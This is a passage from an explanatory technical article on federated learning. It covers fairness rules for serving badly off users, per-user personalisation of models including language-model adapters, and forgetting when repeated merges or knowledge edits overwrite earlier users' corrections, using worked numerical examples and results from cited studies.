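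They suspected that favouring high losses hurts people who could train an excellent model alone. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) later found support for this explanation in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. In a small test with three artificial clients, q-FFL and worst-case training favoured the two clients with noisier data and made the model worse for the client with easy data.

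### When equal losses hurt everyone

A user's loss may be high because their data are noisy or their task is too hard for any model. Suppose the best value of $w$ is 0 for nine users and 1 for the tenth, but the tenth user's data are so noisy that their loss is $(w-1)^2 + 25$. That loss can't fall below 25, whatever $w$ the server chooses.

| Goal | Merged $w$ | Loss of each of the nine | Loss of the tenth user |
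|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.81 |
| Lowest worst case | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Equal gaps | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25.25 |
| Equal losses | 13 | 169 | 169 |

Requiring exactly equal losses makes the model terrible for all ten users. Strengthening a variance penalty moves the model towards this result, and at $\mu = 1$ everyone is already worse off than if we minimised the mean loss. Worst-case protection avoids making everyone worse off, but it still raises nine users' losses a hundredfold to lower the tenth user's by 3%.

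Erraji and colleagues instead propose equalising the gap between the shared model's loss for each user and the lowest loss that user could reach with a local model. Their method, EAGLE, penalises the variance of these gaps. This accounts for noise, but not for every kind of disagreement between users. In the original ten-user example, each user could reach zero loss with a local model, so equalising the gaps still gives $w = 5$.

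A strong penalty on gaps can also make everyone worse off. In a test on handwritten digits, some of which people find ambiguous, plain averaging gave every client a lower loss than its local model. A moderate penalty slightly improved the result for the client with the largest gap. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the variance of the gaps from 0.081 under plain averaging to 0.005, but gave every client a higher loss than its local model.

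EAGLE also needs a good estimate of what each user could achieve alone. A user with little data may have a poor local model, which makes the gap look small, so EAGLE gives that user too little protection.

### Gaining influence by reporting a false loss

These rules also let users gain by exaggerating their losses when the server relies on users to report them. In the ten-user example with $q = 1$, suppose the tenth user always reports three times the true loss. The merged value $w$ rises from 3.25 to about 4.1, which lowers that user's loss from 45.6 to 34.9 and raises each other user's loss from 10.5 to 16.8. If everyone exaggerates threefold, $w$ returns to 3.25, so exaggeration hurts only users who report honestly.

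Worst-case training is easier to exploit. A user who always reports the highest loss eventually receives all the weight and can move $w$ to 10. FeDABoost instead gives more weight to clients that report fewer errors, so a client with ten classes and an error rate of 10% can raise its weight from 4.4 to 16 by claiming to make almost none. Lying can also backfire, since a server that filters out suspicious updates may reject the user's contribution.

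### The case for a floor

People who defend a minimum standard for the worst-served users don't have to defend equality. Mohri and colleagues note that their objective doesn't make better-served groups worse off unless this helps the group with the highest loss. In the noisy example, it stops at $w = 1$ because continuing to 13 wouldn't help that group. Defenders of a minimum standard can also object that the ordinary average depends on whose phones happened to be online and charging during training.

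A floor can also be less demanding than the worst-case rule. Suppose the model in the original ten-user example becomes unusable when a person's loss exceeds 50. The developer can then minimize the mean loss while keeping everyone's loss at or below 50. The solution is $w = 2.93$, which gives the nine users a loss of 8.6 each and a mean of 12.7 across all ten, about half the mean under the worst-case rule. A floor makes most sense when a small improvement lets someone use the model at all. It makes less sense when the high loss is only noise, so the developer should first check whether any model could do better for that user.

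The floor may be a more reliable measure than the gap between users. *MedFL-Stress* (2026), a test of brain-tumour detection at four hospitals, reports that the training methods ranked in the same order under two test conditions when compared by accuracy for the worst-served hospital, but not when compared by the gap between the best- and worst-served hospitals. But with many clients, a floor based on a single client can be very noisy. In *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026), one method's worst-client accuracy had a standard deviation of more than 20 points across three random seeds in four of the test settings. The average for the worst-served tenth of clients, or for a large group chosen in advance, is safer.

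Improving the model for the worst-served users doesn't always make it worse for others. Wang and colleagues found that CRAFT improved results for both the worst-served and best-served tenths of clients. But in the ten-user example, no shared value of $w$ keeps everyone's loss below 25. If 25 is too high for the tenth user, that person needs some parameters of their own.

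## Giving each user some parameters of their own

In the ten-user example, where nine people want 0 and one wants 10, the developer can remove the conflict by keeping $w = 0$ and giving the tenth user a private offset of 10. All ten losses are then zero. This is personalisation, and the private parameters can range from a single offset to a complete copy of the model.

The example is easy because we know each user's ideal value. A real developer has to estimate it from limited, noisy data, and a poor estimate can be worse for that user than the shared value.

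### When a user's own data are enough

Suppose a phone estimates its owner's ideal value by averaging $n$ examples, each with variance $s^2$. This local estimate is right on average, and its expected squared error is $s^2/n$. The shared value comes from so many people that we can ignore its noise, but it is off by $d$ for this user, so its squared error is $d^2$. The table uses $s^2 = 100$ and $d = 3$.

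| Examples | Error of local estimate | Error of shared value | Best weight on local estimate | Error of best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 9 | 0.26 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 9.1 | 9 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 4 | 9 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

With four examples the user should prefer the shared value, and with 25 the local one. The two are about equal at $s^2/d^2$, or 11 examples. But the user can also mix them. If the local estimate gets weight $a$ and the shared value gets $1-a$, the expected error is $a^2 s^2/n + (1-a)^2 d^2$, which is lowest at

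$$a = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + s^2/n}$$

Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, proved a more general version that allows for noise in the shared value. They found that some averaging always helps if the local estimate has any noise, but only while the weight on the shared value is less than twice its best level. For the user with 25 examples, the best weight is 0.31, so any weight above 0.62 is worse than not sharing. At 0.7, the error is 4.8, compared with 4 without sharing.

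The formula also needs $d$, which is unknown. The distance between the local estimate and the shared value gives some indication of it, but for the user with four examples, the expected square of that distance is 34, of which 25 is noise. Subtracting 25 gives the right answer on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, though, the result is negative about 60% of the time, which would suggest that this user is no different from anyone else. Estimating how much users differ in general is usually easier than estimating how much one particular user does.

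### Who gains from pooling

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out who should share when users know how many examples they have but not how unusual they are. Let $v$ be the variance of the users' true values. If $M$ users with $n$ examples each average their estimates, each can expect an error of

$$\frac{s^2}{Mn} + v\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

As more people join, the noise in the first term shrinks and the mismatch in the second grows towards $v$. Everyone gains from a larger group if $n$ is below $s^2/v$, and everyone does best alone if $n$ is above it. In their example, $s^2 = 10$ and $v = 1$, so the threshold is ten examples. Three users with five examples each reduce their error from 2 to 1.33 by pooling. If they have 25 examples each, pooling raises their error from 0.4 to 0.8.

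Users with different amounts of data may want different partners. If two users have five examples each and a third has 25, the two smaller users have an expected error of 1.5 when they pool with each other. Their error rises to 1.55 when the third joins, because weighting by data pulls the average towards the third user. The third user's error also rises slightly, from 0.40 alone to 0.41 in the group.

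Letting users mix the shared model with their own removes most of this conflict. The next table covers three users with 30 examples each and one with 300. Donahue and Kleinberg report every row except the second, which follows from their formula.

| | Error for each small user | Error for the large user |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| One shared model | 1.481 | 0.0966 |
| Each mixes the shared model with their own | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
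| Each chooses a separate weight for every user's model | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

A single shared model would more than quadruple the small users' errors, but with the best mix every user does better than they would alone. The large user gains only about 2%, so even a small drawback to taking part could outweigh the benefit. These are expected errors over the whole population, and Donahue and Kleinberg point out that someone with a very unusual true value may do much worse.

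A later result seems to make mixing unnecessary. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, compared the average squared distance between users' ideal parameters with a threshold proportional to one over the number of examples per user. Below the threshold, no method can improve on federated averaging by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Above it, the same is true of purely local training. A developer can therefore train both ways, compare the results on test data and release the better one.

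The two results agree once we account for the constant factor. In the first table, the best mix helps most with 11 examples, where it halves the error of the better alternative, and it can never do better than that. Chen and colleagues treat a factor of two as no difference, but a user would notice it. Chen and colleagues also accept that more sophisticated methods may do better in practice. Their proof assumes bowl-shaped losses and similar amounts of data per user, so it doesn't cover neural networks. The journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen et al., 2023), adds that federated averaging followed by local training is also optimal up to a constant factor, under further conditions.

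### Ways to divide the parameters

The simplest way to personalise a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on each user's own data. This worked well for Yu and colleagues' Reddit users. The number of training steps determines the mixing weight. In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the local estimate, so after $t$ steps the local estimate has a weight of $1 - 0.8^t$. Training should stop after one or two steps for the user with four examples, and after about five for the user with 25. If it runs for ten steps for the user with four examples, the error rises to 20, more than twice that of the shared value.

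*Ditto* (2020) replaces the stopping rule with a penalty. Each user trains a personal model $v_k$ to minimise

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the user's own loss, $w$ is the shared model and $\lambda$ sets how tightly the two are tied. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is $2s^2/(nd^2)$, which is 5.6 for the user with four examples and 0.9 for the user with 25. One value for everybody would hold heavy users too close to the shared model or leave light users too free.

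In *Ditto*'s tests, fine-tuning improved on the shared model, but training the personal and shared models together did best. Its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of other personalisation methods, and varied slightly less across users. The design also eases the conflict between stopping attackers and learning from unusual people. The server can build $w$ with a defence such as the median, and an honest user whose update the median ignores can still train $v_k$ on their own data. However, the device has to train two models instead of one.

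A developer can also make only some layers personal. All users share the lower layers, which turn an input into features, and each user has their own top layer, which turns those features into an answer. This suits users who need the same information from an input but draw different conclusions. For example, one person may mark an email "urgent" and another may mark it "can wait", though both decisions depend on the sender and the deadline. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2026) warns that the separation is incomplete, because the personal layers still guide the training of the shared ones. A user whose photographs are almost all of cats will push the shared features towards those that help to recognise cats.

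Their own method, FedGRC, keeps all the layers shared and personalises only the classifier. The classifier stores a typical set of features for each class and gives an image the label of the class whose typical features are closest. Client $k$'s typical features for class $c$ are

$$\mu_c + \frac{n_c}{n_c + m_0}\,\big(\mu_c^{(k)} - \mu_c\big)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average over everyone's images, $\mu_c^{(k)}$ is the average over the client's own, $n_c$ is the number of images the client has of that class, and $m_0$ is a constant. This is the mixing formula again, with $m_0$ in place of $s^2/d^2$. If $m_0$ is 11, a client with 25 pictures of dogs and none of ships gets a mostly personal version of "dog" and the shared version of "ship".

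Kim and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment*, apply a similar idea to every parameter during training. Each example gives a slightly different gradient $g$ for a parameter, and their method multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]^2}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]^2}{\mathbb{E}[g]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(g)}$$

If the mean gradient is 1 and its variance is 9, the parameter moves a tenth as far as it otherwise would. With a variance of 0.25, it moves 80% as far. Training therefore mainly changes the parameters on which the user's examples agree. The method also tries to preserve the user's earlier updates when the next merge changes the shared model. Each round of training starts from the new shared model plus the user's previous offset, then weakens the parts of the offset that the latest gradients contradict.

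### Personal shifts inside a language model

For language models, researchers look for the smallest personal change that is still useful. In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) first measured how personal information changes a model's internal features. They gave Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same requests with and without relevant details about the user, and recorded the differences. Each difference was a list of up to 4,096 numbers, but one to four directions explained 80% of the variation across users, and between 20 and 203 explained 95%. Much of the change was shared across users, with smaller individual differences.

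PerFit follows the same pattern. It learns one shift from everybody's data, freezes it, then learns a further shift for each user. Both have the form

$$x \;\to\; x + R^{\top}(Wx + b - Rx)$$

where $x$ is the list of features at some layer. $R$ picks out a few directions and measures $x$ along them, $Wx + b$ gives the values those measurements should have, and $R^{\top}$ converts the difference back into a change to the features. Everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was at that layer. The personal part holds between 0.001% and 0.012% as many numbers as the model has parameters, or about 70,000 to 820,000.

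The researchers tested PerFit on LaMP, a benchmark for predicting what particular people wrote or chose. The table shows four of the six tasks, all scored from 0 to 100. The first two columns show accuracy, and the others show how many words the output shares with the person's own text. OPPU is an earlier method whose personal adapters are 5 to 64 times as large as PerFit's.

| | News categories | Film tags | News headlines | Rewriting tweets |
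|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA adapter | 78.7 | 47.8 | 18.6 | 52.7 |
| Personal LoRA adapter only | 59.1 | 52.8 | 12.0 | 39.8 |
| OPPU | 81.0 | 60.0 | 19.1 | 53.9 |
| PerFit, shared shift only | 79.2 | 46.6 | 18.9 | 49.3 |
| PerFit, personal shift only | 80.3 | 62.0 | 19.4 | 48.3 |
| PerFit, both shifts | 81.8 | 63.0 | 20.7 | 52.5 |

Personal parameters helped most with film tags, presumably because people tag the same film differently. On that task, the personal shift did nearly as well without the shared one as with it. For tweets, the shared adapter did as well as the full method, so personal parameters would have wasted storage. Personal LoRA adapters did worse than the shared one on three of the four tasks, probably because they had too many parameters for one person's data.

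The choice of test users favoured personalisation in one respect, because the roughly 100 users for each task were the ones with the longest histories. The results are also averages, so we can't tell whether some users would have been better off with the shared shift alone.

The results also don't show that personal parameters work better than a text memory. On headlines, Llama 2 scored 3.0 without help and 11.0 when it could look up four of the user's earlier examples, while PerFit scored 20.7. But the shared adapter reached 18.6 with no personal information, so most of the difference came from learning the task. A fairer comparison would give the memory to a model that already had the shared adapter.

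### Early tests on phones

In 2019, Wang and colleagues at Google tested personal keyboard models. Each phone fine-tuned the shared model on the earlier 80% of its owner's typing and measured accuracy on the later 20% before and after. It sent back only the change in accuracy. The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each training step), with reports from hundreds of thousands of phones.

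At the best setting, mean accuracy rose from 0.166 to 0.19, and 47% of users gained at least 2 percentage points. At the worst, which took large steps based on few examples, mean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The change in the mean was a poor guide to how many users gained at least 2 points. One setting raised the mean by 1.8 points, and 29% of users gained that much. Another raised it by only 1.5 points, but 39% of users did, because both large gains and large losses were more common.

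Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a gate, which lets a phone use its personal model only if that model beats the shared one on the owner's test data. They didn't test the gate in live use. It should prevent most large losses in accuracy, but it can miss small ones when there is little test data. Suppose a personal model changes five answers in the test, and each change has a 60% chance of being for the worse. The gate would accept that model about 32% of the time.

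Apple used a different kind of personalisation for speech recognition, described by Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*. Each phone built a private vocabulary from sources such as its owner's contacts and frequently visited places. About 30 shared settings controlled this process, and Apple tuned them across many devices. On requests where words from the private vocabulary had changed the transcript, the error rate fell from 24.4% to 20.1%.

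Only 3.9% of requests to the assistant were of this kind. If they were about as long as other requests, the improvement would lower the overall error rate by less than 0.2 points. The names of a user's friends matter a great deal to that user but have almost no effect on the overall error rate, which is the best argument for keeping them in that user's own parameters.

### What a personal model loses

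A model can get better at its user's everyday tasks while getting worse at everything else. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise eight activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, from movement sensors worn by 15 people. After further training on one person's data, each personal model was more than 80% accurate on that person's test data but only 55% to 70% accurate on everyone's data combined, compared with 81% for the shared model.

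This loss may not matter, since a person's device doesn't need to recognise how a stranger walks. In a second test, the researchers removed one activity from each person's data, retrained all the models, and tested them on that person doing the missing activity. The shared model beat the personal one for all 15 people. This is more worrying, because a device that has adapted to someone may fail to recognise that they are running if they take it up later. Peretti and colleagues suggest keeping the shared model on the device to catch unusual activities.

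Lin and colleagues found the same problem in many existing methods. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs so unevenly among 20 clients that most had few or no examples of some classes. The table compares accuracy on each client's own mixture of classes with accuracy on all ten classes weighted equally. For the last column, they took each client's lowest score among its own mixture, its rarest classes and the classes it had never seen, then averaged those scores over the lowest-scoring quarter of clients.

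| Method | Own mixture (%) | All classes (%) | Weakest ability, worst-served quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 44.8 | 45.0 | 21.8 |
| FedRep: shared features, personal classifier | 88.3 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| FedROD: general classifier plus a personal correction | 89.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| FedGRC | 73.8 | 73.1 | 63.9 |

With FedRep, clients never recognised classes missing from their own training data. A test on each client's usual mixture would not reveal this. Such tests also become easier as the data become more uneven, because a client with only two common classes has fewer classes to tell apart. When the researchers divided the data more unevenly, one earlier method's accuracy on clients' own mixtures rose from 76.8% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on all classes fell from 29.3% to 19.5%.

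FedROD was about twice as accurate as federated averaging on clients' own mixtures and slightly better in the other two columns, so a personal model doesn't have to lose general ability. FedGRC was much better on unfamiliar classes but 15 points worse on its clients' usual photographs. For someone whose needs never change, FedROD is the better choice here. On satellite and aerial images from 135 clients whose differences came partly from real sensors and regions, FedGRC was the most accurate on both kinds of test, at 89.1% and 87.1%. The conflict may therefore be milder in practice than in deliberately extreme tests.

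### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Personal parameters also use memory, battery and training time. In *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?*, Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık (2026) compared six levels of personalisation, from the shared model alone, through a personal classifier and a personal adapter, to retraining every parameter. They scored each level for client $i$ as

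$$U_i = \text{F1}_i - \lambda\,\text{Cost}_i$$

where F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1. The cost runs from 0 for the client's cheapest level to 1 for its most expensive, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. They then asked how far each policy fell short of choosing the best level separately for every client.

| Policy | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| The best single level for all clients | 6.5% |
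| Shared model for all clients | 28.2% |
| A random level for each client | 189% |
| Full retraining for all clients | 409% |

The 409% figure reflects the scoring more than the personalisation. The researchers averaged scores over six values of $\lambda$, the largest being 2. When $\lambda$ is 2, full retraining loses 2 points and can gain at most 1, so its score must be negative. Their cost formula also uses weights they chose themselves rather than measured energy or money.

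The 6.5% is more useful, though it probably overstates the benefit of choosing a level for each client, because the best level on a client's test data is sometimes best only by luck. A developer would therefore lose little by tuning one level for everyone, which is much simpler to run. Deep personalisation wasn't always best even when the score didn't penalise it ($\lambda = 0$). In one very uneven division of CIFAR-10, one of the three deepest levels was best for 53% of clients, and the rest did best with a shallower change or none. Ditto also scored about 10% below the best choice when there was no penalty. But the shared model had only five rounds of training, and a better one might have left less for personalisation to fix.

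Unlike local training, learning together requires devices to exchange updates. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how much accuracy this communication adds. Someone like the user with 300 examples, who gains 2% from sharing, might reasonably decide that the gain isn't worth the extra communication.

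### What personal parameters can't settle

New users have no data, so the best weight on their local estimate is zero and they get the shared model's behaviour. People who rarely use a product may stay close to the shared model for years. Even with personalisation, someone therefore still has to choose whose preferences set the default and how much protection badly served users get, as discussed in earlier sections. Those choices mostly matter for new and light users, because heavy users can move away from a default that doesn't suit them.

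Storage is a smaller problem than it used to be. If each number takes two bytes, PerFit's personal shifts for a million users would fill between 140 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes, compared with 14 petabytes for a million full copies of the model. Keeping the shifts up to date is harder, because each one corrects one particular shared model and may fit badly once the developer releases another. Personal parameters can also reveal private information about their owner, so a developer who keeps them on a server has to protect them as carefully as the original data.

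The hardest cases arise when a user's own data are a bad guide to what the model should do. If someone often types "their" for "there", a keyboard that learns to suggest the mistake will get a higher accuracy score, and a gate that tests on the same person's typing will approve the change. A chatbot could likewise learn from a user who keeps telling it that antibiotics cure flu. A personal adapter would stop the false claim from reaching other people, but the user who believes it would hear it more often, and per-user reward models have the same weakness.

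Personal models therefore need a second test that doesn't depend on the user's data, with questions of fact and safety that have the same right answers for everyone. A developer with a million users probably can't run a long test on every adapter, but could run a short one on each and a longer one on those that differ most from the shared model. The size of the difference is an imperfect guide, because a small change can reverse a medical answer.

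## Merging again and again without losing earlier users' gains

A correction that survives one merge can disappear in the next, so even small losses per merge add up. If each merge broke 1% of the corrections that still worked, half would be gone after 69 merges. A model that changed every five hours, as Cursor's can, would lose that many in about two weeks.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or corrections when a model trains on new ones. It can happen even when users don't disagree. Suppose a model has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and answers an input $(x_1, x_2)$ with $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The right answer is 1 for user A's input, $(1, 1)$, and 0 for user B's input, $(1, 0)$. Whenever someone complains, the developer makes the smallest change to the parameters that fixes that person's answer.

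| Step | $(w_1, w_2)$ | A's answer (should be 1) | B's answer (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A complains | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B complains | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A complains again | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B complains again | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |

If both users keep complaining, the parameters approach $(0, 1)$, which is right for both. But if A complains only once, B's first correction undoes half of A's gain, and no later correction restores it.

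### Users who rarely take part

Many phones are in A's position. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, used a record of when 1,000 phones were charging and on Wi-Fi, the usual conditions for federated training. Of these phones, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% were available less than half the time. Fairness rules such as q-FFL compare only the users who take part in a round, so their results can look satisfactory while absent users fall behind.

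Their remedy includes choosing among the available phones with probability inversely proportional to each phone's availability. A phone that is available a tenth of the time gets ten times the weight of one that is always available, so in the long run every phone takes part equally often. This can't work if each phone should join 5% of rounds but one is available in only 2%. Even when phones take part equally often, other users' updates can undo a correction during the long gaps between a phone's turns.

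In *FlexFed*, Alosaime and Jhumka (2025) simulated 100 devices that learned to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy from its previous best, separately for each device and activity, so that an improvement on walking couldn't hide a decline on climbing stairs. Irregular participation increased forgetting, especially for rare activities. Their method, which has devices save examples of rare activities when memory is short and train while offline, reduced forgetting.

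Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted individual answers that went from right to wrong, as Mueller and Street did. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Corrections to how a model responds may be lost more easily than corrections to its facts. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that the most visible forgetting was in behaviour. After instruction tuning on legal material, a measure of response completeness fell by 18.5% for Gemma models and 14.1% for Llama models, but only 0.9% for Qwen models.

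### Four kinds of defence

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-parameter model, training on A's old example together with B's new one gives $(0, 1)$, which fits both examples. But the developer has to keep the old examples. In federated learning the server never has them, and a phone with little memory may have deleted them.

Another defence penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

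$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $I_i$ estimates how much parameter $i$ mattered. Both parameters mattered equally to A. If $\lambda$ and both $I_i$ are 1, B's correction moves the model from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.25, 0.5)$, which gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. Neither answer is right, because the penalty treats each parameter separately and misses that raising $w_2$ could make up for lowering $w_1$.

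SLIFT and C3PO use anchoring, which keeps the model's outputs on chosen inputs close to an earlier version's. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it preserves old mistakes along with old corrections. Anchoring on unrelated questions might not protect A at all.

The last approach stores new learning in a separate adapter and leaves the old one frozen. This overwrites nothing, but the system must choose which adapter to load. A variant called O-LoRA uses the adapters together and restricts each new one to directions orthogonal to those of earlier ones. A's correction moved the parameters along $(1, 1)$, so B's has to move them along $(1, -1)$, which leads to $(0, 1)$. With only two parameters, no orthogonal direction is left for a third user.

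*Geometry Conflict* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on Qwen3 language models. In one test the models learned 14 academic subjects in turn, and in another they learned mathematics and then programming. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Method | 14 subjects, 8B model | 14 subjects, 14B model | Maths and code, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in turn, no defence | 55.2 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
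| EWC | 60.4 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Replay | 59.6 | 66.5 | 75.9 |
| Their merging method | 63.7 | 67.8 | 74.3 |
| Training on everything at once | 65.3 | 68.6 | 74.6 |

Every defence helped, but none was consistently the best. On the 14 subjects, training on everything at once worked best, so a developer who is allowed to keep all accepted corrections should consider occasionally retraining from the original model.

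They also studied which updates do harm. For each layer they computed $\Delta^{\top}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change to the layer's weights, to measure which input directions an update affects and how strongly. Forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the mismatch between the updates and the model's current state, compared with 0.48 for the size of the update and 0.30 for the mismatch between pairs of updates. The first correlation was 0.16 in the smallest model and 0.86 in the largest. Comparing a new update with everything the model has accumulated therefore makes more sense than comparing it with each old update separately. Even so, a correlation of 0.59 is too weak for this comparison to replace testing.

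### CollabEdit: merging factual corrections

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a language model by directly adjusting a few of the model's layers. In *COLLABEDIT*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when several parties edit their own copies of a model and a server merges the results without seeing the edits.

They mainly used an editing method called MEMIT, which treats a layer's weights $W$ as a lookup table. The features of a subject, such as a person's name, are the key $k$, and $Wk$ is what the table returns. To store new facts with keys $K$, MEMIT changes the weights by

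$$\Delta = R K^{\top} (C + K K^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $R$ is the difference between the desired outputs and the current ones. $C$ summarises the keys of facts the model already knows, so the formula mostly avoids directions that those facts use.

Simple merging fails because each party calculates $\Delta$ from its own keys alone. Suppose ten parties make the same edit to a layer with one weight, and $k$, $R$ and $C$ all equal 1. Each party's change is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. If one party made all ten edits together, the change would be $10/(1+10) \approx 0.91$. Averaging the ten changes gives 0.5, which is too small, and summing them gives 5, which is far too large. When the edits concern unrelated facts, the sum is about right, but averaging shrinks each edit to a tenth of its size.

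CollabEdit reverses each party's last step, adds up the results and applies one shared inverse:

$$\Delta_{\text{merged}} = \Big[\sum_i \Delta_i\,(C + K_i K_i^{\top})\Big]\Big(C + \sum_j K_j K_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

In the example, each party contributes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the right answer is $10/11$. For MEMIT, the formula gives a layer exactly the same update as making all the edits in one place. The parties send $K_iK_i^{\top}$ instead of $K_i$ because many different sets of keys give the same product. When a product combined at least eight edits, an attack designed to recover the text did little better than random text.

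The main test merged ten copies of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, each with 500 edits. The edits were false statements, such as that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The first two columns show how often the model rated the new answer above the old one. The third shows how often it still rated the true answer higher for related subjects, such as Montesquieu's mother tongue. The score is the harmonic mean of the three.

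| Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Related facts kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 14.8 | 17.2 | 83.5 | 21.8 |
| Simple average | 54.7 | 41.3 | 78.0 | 54.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3 | 72.8 | 50.2 | 63.4 |
| CollabEdit | 99.1 | 96.0 | 57.1 | 78.9 |
| All edits in one place | 99.3 | 96.1 | 57.2 | 79.0 |

Zheng and colleagues call their method non-destructive, meaning that merging adds almost no damage beyond what editing causes. But editing itself reduced the share of related questions on which the model preferred the true answer from 83% to 57%, so people who never asked for an edit would have been worse off.

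They also examined three ways in which edits interfere with one another:

- **Overlap** occurs when several parties make the same edit. Repeating an edit brings $R$ close to zero, so a tiny $R$ can reveal a duplicate. Too many duplicates can weaken other edits.
- **Conflict** occurs when parties give different answers for the same subject and relation. Adding 5,000 contradictory edits to 5,000 existing ones cut the share of the original edits that GPT-J gave as its top answer from 92.0% to 48.8%.
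- **Forgetting** occurs when later, unrelated edits weaken earlier ones. After 1,000 more rounds of editing, success on the old facts had fallen from 99.3% to 84.6%, and on reworded questions from 96.1% to 76.9%.

When edits conflict, Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping one by a fixed rule, such as first come, first served, and having its owner reinforce it with related facts. On 1,000 conflicting pairs, this raised how often the model gave the chosen answer from 37% to 77.6%. The rule doesn't check which answer is true. If the edits arrive in different rounds, the later one overwrites the earlier one. Zheng and colleagues describe this as naturally resolving the conflict, but a user whose correct edit came first loses it.

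Their defence against forgetting adds the keys from finished rounds to $C$, so that later edits avoid them as well. With this change, success on the old facts after 1,000 rounds was 97.3%, and 91.6% on reworded questions. The two-parameter model shows why. If $C$ contains A's key, the formula corrects B's answer by lowering $w_1$ and raising $w_2$ by the same amount, which leaves A's answer at 1. (In this test, the researchers made each round's edits in one place and didn't merge separate copies.)

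Without the defence, the combined score fell only from 79.0 to 74.7, which understates the forgetting because related facts recovered as the edits faded. CollabEdit also assumes that all parties are honest, and it works on facts with a clear subject and answer, which doesn't fit a preference such as wanting shorter emails.

### Learning from replies, one preference after another

Preferences can also accumulate from ordinary conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use self-distillation, as SLIFT does, but without sorting the feedback first. After the user replies, they show the model the original request together with that reply and recalculate the probability of every token in its earlier answer. Each token $y_i$ gets the value

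$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. Training makes tokens with positive values more likely and tokens with negative values less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no and gets "YES, water is wet." The user then complains that they wanted only yes or no. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 60% to 3%, that token's value is about −3. Replies that change the subject give values near zero and so have little effect.

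To test whether learned preferences last, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 interactions, introducing a new preference every 500. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, simulated the users and judged the results. The users disliked emojis, filler praise such as "Good question", and long, heavily formatted answers. Qwen3-8B learned each preference in turn and kept the earlier ones, compared with its version from just before each preference was introduced.

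The researchers chose these three preferences to be compatible. A short, plain answer satisfies all of them, and training on one may reinforce the others. The result doesn't show that a model can keep conflicting preferences.

Another of their experiments suggests that it can't. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B for a user who liked concise, casual answers, then reversed the preference after 250 interactions. The model quickly switched to detailed, professional answers. A single user who changes their mind wants this, but if the two preferences had belonged to different people sharing a model, the second person's updates would have erased the first person's gains.

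### One adapter, three tasks

How much a model forgets depends on the model as well as the method. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. They used 500 examples per task and no defence against forgetting, and tested the model on all three tasks after each stage. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with starting figures calculated from the changes they report.

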